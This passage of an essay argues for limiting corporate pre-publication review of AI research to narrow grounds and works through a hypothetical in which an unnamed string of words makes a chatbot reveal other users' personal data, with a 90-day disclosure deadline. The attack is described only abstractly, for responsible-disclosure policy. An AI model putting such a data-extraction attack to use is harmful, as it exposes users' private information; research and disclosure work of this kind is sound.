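Limited review causes little bias because its grounds for objection mostly don't depend on whether the result is good news. An internal dataset's name is just as secret whether the chatbot passed or failed the test, so *r* stays close to 1. A deadline also turns many refusals into delays. When reviewers can object to conclusions or tone, they respond to the result itself, which lowers *r*. The arguments about secrets, errors and privacy therefore support limited review, and the critics' arguments are strongest against broad review.

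Google reviewed Gebru's paper on broad grounds, since one complaint was that the paper was too bleak. DeepMind's embargo has a time limit, but "strategic" is too vague to count as a listed ground. METR's terms with Anthropic protect METR's conclusions better than they limit the grounds for redaction. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which must cover much of what an evaluator sees there.

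Reviewers can use a listed reason as an excuse to cut something from a paper. Authors, like outside evaluators, therefore need the right to say that reviewers made a serious cut and which reason they gave.

This distinction doesn't settle how long a company may keep a training method secret. Secrecy deprives other scientists of useful knowledge, but it is less likely to mislead them, since few people would assume a company has no method just because it hasn't published one.

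### A hard case: an unpatched weakness

Suppose researchers discover that a certain string of words makes their company's chatbot reveal other users' personal data, and nobody has fixed the flaw. Criminals can use the string if the researchers publish at once, but if they never do, users will go on trusting the chatbot with private information and outside scientists can't help find a defence.

Under a limited review, the company could delay the paper for up to 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives other companies that long to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If engineers fix the chatbot in 40 days, the authors can publish everything then. If they haven't fixed it after 90 days, reviewers can remove the string but must leave in the finding that the chatbot reveals personal data.

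The deadline should run from the day the researchers report the flaw, because engineers may never find a complete fix. Without a deadline, secrecy can last for decades, as it did with IBM's attack on codes. A fixed limit also carries a risk, because criminals can learn that such an attack exists even from a paper that omits the string. An extension could be justified for a very dangerous flaw, as long as someone outside the product team grants it and sets a new end date.

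A broad review would let the product team object that the paper makes the chatbot look worse than a rival's, or ask the authors to write that the chatbot "may occasionally reproduce" personal data, though neither would protect users.

DeepMind's stated policy of responsible disclosure is consistent with a limited review, but its reported refusal to publish a paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses is not. A delay would have been justified to give OpenAI time to fix the weaknesses, but fear of seeming hostile is a concern about tone.

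Carlini's rule that security research should be "open by default" allows exceptions, so Carlini and DeepMind might agree to delay the chatbot paper for 90 days. But the rule would require reviewers to justify the delay, while DeepMind often required authors to justify publishing at all.
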